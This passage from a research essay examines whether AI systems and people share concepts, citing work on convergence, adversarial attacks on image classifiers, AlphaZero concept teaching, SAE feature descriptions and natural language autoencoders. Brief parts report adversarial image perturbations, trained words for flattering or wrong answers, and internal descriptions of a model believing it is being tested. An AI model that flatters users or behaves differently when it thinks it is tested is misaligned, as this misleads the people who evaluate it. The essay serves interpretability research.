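*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to match concepts by complexity. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, measured with or without access to a trained model. The acquisition test needs the measure without access, because matching two concepts by their complexity given the learner's model would remove the difference the test is meant to detect.

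In the nearest existing experiment, Vera (2026, *Lexical Consensus*) taught made-up words such as "slithy" and "vorpal" to simple programs that worked with the fixed output of a pretrained vision model. Words for one category, such as frogs, were the easiest to learn, followed by words for two similar categories. The programs stayed close to chance on words for two very different categories. In a preregistered follow-up, the closeness of two categories in the vision model explained about a quarter of the variation that their relatedness in meaning left unexplained. Relatedness in meaning added almost nothing beyond that closeness.

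This result shows that some concepts are much easier than others for a given learner, but the vision model never learned anything new. Some of the failure also came from the main program's design, because it stored one average for each word, and an average of two very different categories resembles neither. A full test would withhold some experience from a learner, supply it later, and compare how fast it learned another learner's concept with how fast it learned an equally complex arbitrary one. The test should also use learners with different architectures, since two networks of one design might find a concept easy only because of that design. People can also be the learners, as when researchers taught grandmasters a program's chess concepts.

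### Residue

Researchers can fit the best map from each network to the other, limiting the maps' capacity as any comparison of networks requires, and then examine what each map fails to predict. Unpredicted parts in only one network are good evidence that its abstractions include the other's, but unpredicted parts in both are harder to interpret.

Suppose that a gear's velocity (ω), temperature (T) and mass vary independently and by equal amounts. If one learner tracks velocity and temperature and another tracks velocity and mass, predicting the second learner's quantities from the first's leaves mass unexplained, and the reverse prediction leaves temperature. Both are single quantities that a third learner might well track. If instead one learner tracks ω + T and the other tracks ω + 2T, the best linear prediction of the second from the first is 1.5(ω + T), which leaves 0.5(T − ω). The reverse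 prediction leaves a multiple of 2ω − T. These leftovers are blends, and other pairs of learners with different blends would generally leave different ones. The test therefore depends on whether the leftovers match single items on a list written beforehand.

### A controlled experiment

A researcher could run all four tests in an artificial world with 12 independent factors. The values of some factors would fall into separate clusters, while others would vary smoothly. Each factor would affect many of the readings that learners receive, so no learner would depend on a single reading.

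| Condition | Learner A | Learner B | What to expect if each learner recovers its factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Senses 1–4 | Senses 1–8 | B predicts all of A, and A predicts half of B |
| Overlapping | Senses 1–6 | Senses 4–9 | Each predicts half of the other |
| Disjoint | Senses 1–6 | Senses 7–12 | Neither predicts the other |
| Cross-cutting goals | Senses all 12, needs only factor 1 + factor 2 | Senses all 12, needs only factor 1 + 2 × factor 2 | Each predicts all of the other |

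The first three results follow from the set-up, so they are mainly useful for checking that the measurements work. The interesting questions are whether learners separate the factors they sense, and whether a learner that later receives a new factor acquires it faster than it would an equally complex blend.

In the fourth condition, an efficient learner with one narrow goal should keep only its blend. The researcher would then add tasks and gradually change the weights in each goal. On the shared-set view, learners should soon replace their blends with the separate factors, whatever the weights. If concepts are rivals, the learned concepts should keep changing with the weights. Harwood's essay reports a similar suggestion, that small changes in goals should barely affect a learner's abstractions and only enormous changes should affect them much.

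The researcher also needs a second world without a preferred list, such as Eisenstat's random walk, where learners can choose their cut points freely. Any test that finds a sparse shared set there is faulty. In the first world, the factors should not be too obvious. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes conditions for checking that a network's internal model isn't a trivial consequence of its data or task. Even a complete success would show only that learners find a list when one exists, not that the real world has one.

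*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) comes closest to this design. Transformers were trained on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the area of a triangle. They saw the cities' code numbers and the answers, but not the coordinates. Networks trained on one task arranged the cities very differently from networks trained on another. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers studied, even when they had no task in common.

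This is good evidence that training on more tasks makes representations agree, because the networks trained on single tasks also performed well. It is weaker evidence for a shared set, because every task depends on the same two coordinates, so the networks couldn't learn different parts of a larger set. A rotated map would work equally well for most of the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether learners avoid blending the two coordinates. All the networks also had the same architecture.

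Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, to a network that had learned all seven tasks. After further training on the angle task, the network could use the new cities in other tasks, but after further training on the distance task it couldn't. Training on distance plus a second task often gave worse results than training on the second task alone, and errors in locating the new cities from the network's activity were nearly ten times larger. A network that had Atlantis in its original training located those cities as well as any others.

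The failure therefore came from how the network learned about the new cities, not from the cities themselves. Slow learning in the acquisition test could likewise reflect a poor teaching method, even when the concept is natural. The failure also counts against a simple reading of sub-claim 1c, that a capable learner easily absorbs whatever it has missed.

### Shared data and shared design

Existing models are poor subjects for these tests because their training data overlap. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models cannot be fully independent, but notes that vision and language models at least learn from different kinds of data. This removes only part of the problem, because people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Training models on artificial worlds avoids the problem, and comparing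 models with animal brains reduces it.

Architecture can also produce agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.61 for the trained models and 0.86 for untrained ones. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that much apparent convergence is architectural. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one can't measure the similarity that comes from the data, since the result would be negative. Training may have replaced similarity due to architecture with a smaller amount that reflects the data. The scores alone can't show how large that amount is, so every test needs untrained networks and several architectures.

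### Agreement on ordinary inputs

Image classifiers that agree with people on ordinary photographs can label an apple a toaster after a tiny alteration to the image. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) distinguish agreement in most cases from agreement in all cases. A fixed set of test pictures can measure the first, but testing for the second requires an active search for disagreements.

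One attempt to bring classifiers closer to human vision imitates the eye, which constantly moves and sees the same object at different levels of sharpness. The classifier receives each picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise, shifts and small changes of contrast and colour, and judges all four versions together. It also combines predictions from its intermediate layers, because a picture of a dog altered so that the final layer classifies it as a car often still produces dog-like activity in earlier layers.

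Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested image classifiers that they hadn't trained on altered pictures. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, they reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 48% on CIFAR-100. The changes that altered the classifier's answer tended to make sense to people.

Kulveit considers the last result the most important. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white areas as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by adding spikes and colouring the animal green. In Kulveit's reading, learners trained on internet pictures converge on human-like visual abstractions, but only if the architecture enforces some consistency across scales. Ordinary classifiers have somewhat different abstractions, which happen to coincide with ours on natural images.

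Later, stronger tests weaken part of this case. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found accuracies of only 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Some of the changes made sense to people and others didn't, so the classifiers evidently used some of the cues that people use but also relied on others. Changes that make sense to people therefore don't prove that the classifiers had human concepts. If anything, these results strengthen Kulveit's more general point that agreement on ordinary pictures can hide differences.

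Experiments with metamers give similar evidence. Metamers are artificial inputs matched to a network's activity, like those of Athanasiadis and colleagues. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Feather and colleagues found in 2023 that people were near chance at recognising images and sounds matched to networks' deep layers. Training the networks on deliberately altered inputs helped most, but didn't close the gap between people and networks.

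*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that people recognised metamers more easily when the images matched several networks at once. One explanation is that the networks share a core with people, and that each network's peculiarities largely cancel out when an image has to match several of them. The finding fits the shared-set claim, but the networks' common training data could also explain it.

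Disagreement about strange inputs can't by itself refute the shared-set claim, so a better test is to train the systems on a much wider range of inputs. If the disagreements disappear, the learners were missing data. If they remain until someone changes the architecture, that supports Kulveit's view that the abstractions depend on the learner's design.

### Can defenders explain away every failure?

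Harwood complained that failures to converge never seem to count against natural abstractions. Defenders can always say that the learners had different data or senses, were too small, or had overly narrow goals.

A defender of the shared set might say that a learner lacks a concept because it had too little data, was too small or had goals that were too narrow. Researchers can test these explanations by checking whether more data, a larger model or more tasks, respectively, produce the missing concept. Before they begin, they can choose the remedy, its amount, the acceptable error, the candidate concepts and a measure of generality that doesn't mention those concepts. If the gap remains after the chosen remedy, the case counts against a shared set, and the defender can't switch to another explanation. Enough such cases among broadly capable learners would refute the claim that they learn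 parts of one shared set.

Harwood's charge seems fair against much of the informal debate, where nobody fixed these things in advance, but it doesn't show that the claim is untestable. Kulveit's alternative faces a similar charge, because Kulveit can attribute any agreement to shared pressures and any failure to a difference between learners. To avoid it, Kulveit has to specify which differences matter. The suggestion that human-like vision depends on consistency across scales is specific enough to test, and the low accuracies under stronger attacks suggest that such consistency isn't enough.

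## What is lost when a machine's finer concepts are put into human words?

Even if people and machines draw on one set of abstractions, people still have to put the machine's concepts into words. The theorems on natural latents give conditions under which one learner can recover another's concept, but a person who could recover a concept may still have no word for it. We can treat translation as a map from machine concepts to human words. The loss depends on how the machine's categories relate to the human ones.

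Suppose a machine monitors engines and sorts their sounds into eight kinds, all equally common. Mechanics have two words for these sounds, "hum" and "knock", and each word covers four of the eight kinds. Specifying the kind takes 3 bits and the word supplies only 1, so the translation loses 2. But the word is never wrong, because each kind falls under exactly one word. The loss affects only reports from the machine. If a mechanic tells the machine to stop every engine that knocks, it can follow the instruction exactly.

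Now suppose that the concepts cut across each other, with the mechanics' boundary running through two of the eight kinds, so that mechanics call half the sounds in each of these kinds a hum and the other half a knock. The machine doesn't distinguish these halves, so knowing its kind for a sound leaves an average of 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the mechanics' word (a full bit for a quarter of the sounds). Knowing the word leaves 2.25 bits of uncertainty about the kind. Whichever word the machine uses for the two divided kinds, mechanics will disagree with it about one sound in eight, and it will make the same mistakes when it follows their instructions.

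People may also have no word for something the machine tracks, such as the engine's magnetic field. Conditional entropy measures this in the same way as a finer concept, because in both cases the machine makes a distinction that people don't. In practice, though, a mechanic who knows about knocks can learn to divide them, but would have to learn the idea of a magnetic field from the beginning.

### When does the loss matter?

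Losing 2 bits does no harm if the mechanics only have to choose a workshop based on whether the engine hums or knocks. It does harm when a decision depends on a difference between sounds that share one word. Suppose one of the four kinds of knock means a bearing is about to fail. Stopping an engine needlessly costs 1 unit, and failing to stop one with a bad bearing costs 10. A mechanic who is told only "knock" should stop the engine, but three in four of these stops will be needless.

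| Vocabulary | Bits conveyed | Bits lost | Average cost per sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for every sound | 0 | 3 | 0.875 |
| Hum, knock | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Bearing knock, anything else | 0.54 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Hum, bearing knock, other knock | 1.41 | 1.59 | 0 |
| A word for each kind | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The words "hum" and "knock" convey almost twice as much information as a vocabulary that only separates bad bearings from everything else, but they lead to worse decisions. The number of bits lost is therefore a poor measure of the harm done.

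Shannon's rate-distortion theory is a general way to choose which distinctions to keep. Let d(m, w) be the cost of acting on the word w when the machine's concept is m. For each average cost D that people are willing to accept, the theory finds the least information that the words W must carry about the concepts M:

R(D) = min I(M;W), with the average of d(M,W) no greater than D

For the bearing decision, R(0) is 0.54 bits. The compression account of colour naming involves a similar trade-off, but the goal is accuracy about the colour instead of good decisions.

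The smallest fix is to add qualifiers. Dividing "knock" into "bearing knock" and "other knock" adds only 0.41 bits and removes the whole cost. But somebody has to know in advance which distinction will matter. If one kind of hum turned out to signal a coolant leak, the new terms would not help identify it. Recovering all eight kinds would take two yes-or-no qualifiers on each word, and a machine with millions of concepts would need far more. A qualifier also cannot supply a distinction that the machine lacks. For the two kinds that straddle the boundary, the machine could only warn that mechanics might use either word.

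### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that it still developed many human chess concepts, by predicting them from its internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

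AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared its activity along the line of play it preferred with its activity along worse lines. For each comparison, they looked for a direction v in the activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity in a worse one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.) Among the directions that qualified, they chose one with few non-zero entries, in the hope that it would capture a single reason for the plan. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

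Most of the resulting directions were useless for teaching. The researchers tested them by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They kept a direction only if the student initially chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept, and then improved after training on some of those positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test then kept a direction only if activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activity from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests. Passing the novelty test suggests that human games seldom express a concept, but does not show that no human has it.

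Each grandmaster then tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

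Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because a gain of 11 puzzles spread over 8 improvements, 3 ties and 2 declines implies a standard error of at least 0.32. Even with an error of 0.32, the gain is about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A more serious weakness is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated solutions, although it did compare the student networks with networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, but they think players at this level already do so routinely.

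The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts, as sub-claim 1c would predict. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that were hard to teach to another network.

It also isn't clear that human players lacked these concepts altogether. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster studying the concept wanted to put it at once. The weakness allows a queen sacrifice several moves later for a long-term advantage. Chess players already have names for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen, but combining them in this kind of position was new. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

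The researchers taught with examples because they found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. Their rough label for another concept, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", presumably also fits many unrelated plans. Teaching with examples avoids this loss but takes a lot of work, since each player had to analyse 36 to 48 difficult positions. It also leaves us unsure what the player has learned, because four examples fit many different rules.

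*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one of the failures. The concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a practice puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Some may have understood a concept without trusting it enough to act on it, in which case the scores would understate what they learned.

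### Inventing new words

A concept that people can learn but not name is awkward to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such concepts, and also for human concepts that machines lack. They accept that a long enough description could probably express any concept in existing words. But speakers of a language without the word "house" would need a cumbersome phrase each time, and couldn't easily form words like "houseboat". People are also less likely to assume that they already understand a concept if its name is new. For example, researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment-M" would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment.

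To teach a language model a new word, researchers add the word to its vocabulary and adjust only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. In one test, a model had to find a secret number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of success. A new word trained to mean "different from your earlier answers" made its guesses much more varied.

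That word carried a human concept to the machine. The researchers also tried the reverse by training a word on the answers the model itself marked highest. The model gave an average mark of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when asked for answers that were "extremely not" this word. The difference is modest, but the word worked under negation without being trained for it. The low-scoring answers were often refusals, which showed the researchers something about the kind of answer the model rates poorly.

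Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, measured how much of a new word's effect remains when it is translated into English. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer, then asked the model what each word meant. Another model condensed the replies into a paragraph of instructions. They replaced the new word with this paragraph, or with a one-word synonym the model had suggested, and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% means the model's usual behaviour and 100% means a match with the training examples.

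| Kind of answer | New word | Paragraph | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, a paragraph of English keeps most of the effect, while a single existing word loses most of it. But the results vary widely, and for the overuse of "like", even the paragraph lost two-thirds of the effect.

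This test measures how the translation affects the model, not what a person would understand from it. One of the model's synonyms for the word that meant "one sentence long" was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and cut a different model's median from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker wouldn't expect this effect, and Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A translation can therefore keep much of a concept's effect on machines and still mislead people.

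These experiments mostly show that machines can learn our new words, because nearly all the concepts in them came from people. The word that came closest to naming a machine's own concept described answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The smaller model produced such answers 67% of the time when it had learned the word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. There is much less evidence that people can learn to use a machine's words. New words are also worth learning only if they are close enough to what people already know and used often enough.

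Researchers can use a new word without fully understanding it. For instance, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word to stand for an unwanted trait, includes it in every prompt while the model learns from data that might teach the trait, and leaves it out when people use the model. The method relies on the word being hard to invoke by accident, whereas a shared vocabulary needs words that are easy to invoke.

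### How accurate are descriptions of features?

Most attempts to put a language model's concepts into words start from the features of a sparse autoencoder. One language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of it. A second model, the judge, uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in other text.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested such descriptions for Pythia-160M. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the collection of text. In a simpler test, where the judge had to separate passages that activated a feature from passages that didn't, the score was 0.66 to 0.69, with 0.5 for guessing. These averages were fairly stable, but the scores of individual features were not. On most measures, the ten best-described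 features in one random sample of text overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict.

A judge can pass some tests of a description without reading it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored tests of features from GPT-2, in which the judge decides whether the marked words in a passage fit a description. The passages that activated a feature nearly always had the strongest activity at their centre. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the central word was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which words had been marked, and under a less favourable assumption the rule scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. Either way, a high score on this test is weak evidence that a description is accurate.

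Chen then removed the clue by using ordinary text cut at random points. One judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' activity when it was given the correct descriptions, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled between features. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, but the judge's predictions account for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity. Some of the shortfall may come from the judge, since a weaker model scored only 0.194 on the same kind of test.

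Descriptions also tend to be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) discusses a feature that responds to "stop" only at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" still scored well because the test mainly measured whether it covered the cases where the feature was active. This problem gets worse as features become more specific. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore recommends also testing descriptions on passages that don't activate the feature, since these make up more than 99.99% of the relevant text.

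An accurate description can fit many features and leave out the differences between them, as with the eight engine sounds. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured this loss in 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" alone applied to 101 features. By the same calculation as for the sounds, identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.5 bits, and knowing its label leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

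The figure of 2.85 bits probably overstates the conceptual loss. The 101 "plural nouns" features came from 18 places across two models, so anyone who knew a feature's location could rule out many of the others. Some may also be near-copies of one concept at successive layers. But the label also dropped real distinctions that experts had recorded in their notes. For example, one feature responded to plural nouns in algebra, and another to plural nouns in several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes containing qualifications such as "mostly" or "except" that the label omitted. Keeping these notes would be an easy way to reduce the loss.

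Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, because "plural nouns" can score well for all 101 features. McCann proposes asking the judge to distinguish passages that activate one feature from passages that activate a similar one. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, this would cost roughly 32 times as much as an ordinary test. Reusing descriptions could save some money elsewhere, since Ognev and colleagues found that labels for one shared dictionary could serve four models. But any distinction a shared label leaves out would be lost for every model.

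### Training machines to use human concepts

Developers could change the machine so that its categories match those people already have words for, instead of finding better words for the machine's own categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues took a step towards this by retraining vision models, whose similarity judgements moved closer to people's. In the engine example, a machine trained to divide the sounds where mechanics do would no longer misuse "hum" and "knock".

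Training a machine to use human concepts can make it worse at its task, just as a learner with three categories made more errors when it had to keep a two-category learner's boundary. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's flexibility in chess comes partly from giving less weight to the value of pieces than people do. Training it to share human priorities might make its plans easier to explain but weaker.

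Training a machine to give reports in human terms takes less work than changing its concepts, but it leaves the finer distinctions in place. The machine might label two sounds "knock" and still stop the engine for only one of them. Someone who relied on the reports couldn't predict which one.

### Can a fluent translation hide what it loses?

A natural language autoencoder translates a model's internal state into English without relying on a fixed list of features. In the version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one copy of a language model turns the activity at a layer into a few short passages, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from those passages alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, and that accuracy directly measures how much of the activity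 the words preserve.

After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activity, compared with 30% to 40% when the two copies had learned only from summaries of the preceding text. The remaining 20% to 40% was lost in putting the activity into words. The share of what matters that people lose could be different, because a small part of the variance could contain the distinction on which a decision depends.

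The descriptions also include false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might wrongly claim that the text mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and checked important findings by other methods. One description suggested the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". To test this, they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's state. The planned rhyme changed about half the time, which is fairly good evidence that the description had picked out something the model was using.

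Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a state. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without showing what it is about. The reconstruction test doesn't require the English to be true or even readable. The English stays readable because the two copies first learn from ordinary summaries and a penalty discourages drift from that style. The translation can therefore be worded just as confidently whether it has kept a distinction, lost it or replaced it with a familiar idea.

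One example is the description of a model as believing it is being tested. Such descriptions become less common when researchers make the prompts more realistic, which suggests that they reflect a real difference between the prompts. But the underlying state might represent only that a prompt looks artificial. "Believes it is being tested" would then be a misleading name for a concept that only partly overlaps with the human one, and making the prompts more realistic wouldn't reveal the mistake.

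*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a later study, provides some evidence in favour of the descriptions. It asked the model Qwen3-8B to work out hidden facts about a text, such as the native language of the author of an English essay. For almost all of 32 ways of wording the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own internal states than when it read the text. The descriptions must therefore have made some true information easier to use. However, the translator was also built from Qwen3-8B, so the model might have been able to use associations that would mean nothing to a person, such as "lack" for a short answer. Using human readers or an unrelated model would be a stricter test.

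Translators also need updating as models change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a translator made for one model still worked on lightly retrained versions, with little loss in reconstruction. But a small average loss could hide a new distinction that the old translator cannot express.

Anyone who relies on a translation can test it for hidden losses. They can collect internal states that receive the same description and check whether the machine acts differently on them. If it does, the description has merged concepts that affect the machine's behaviour. In the engine example, they would play the machine many sounds that it labels "knock" and record when it stops the engine. They can also give people the descriptions and ask them to predict what the machine will do, using cases where different readings of the words lead to different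 predictions.
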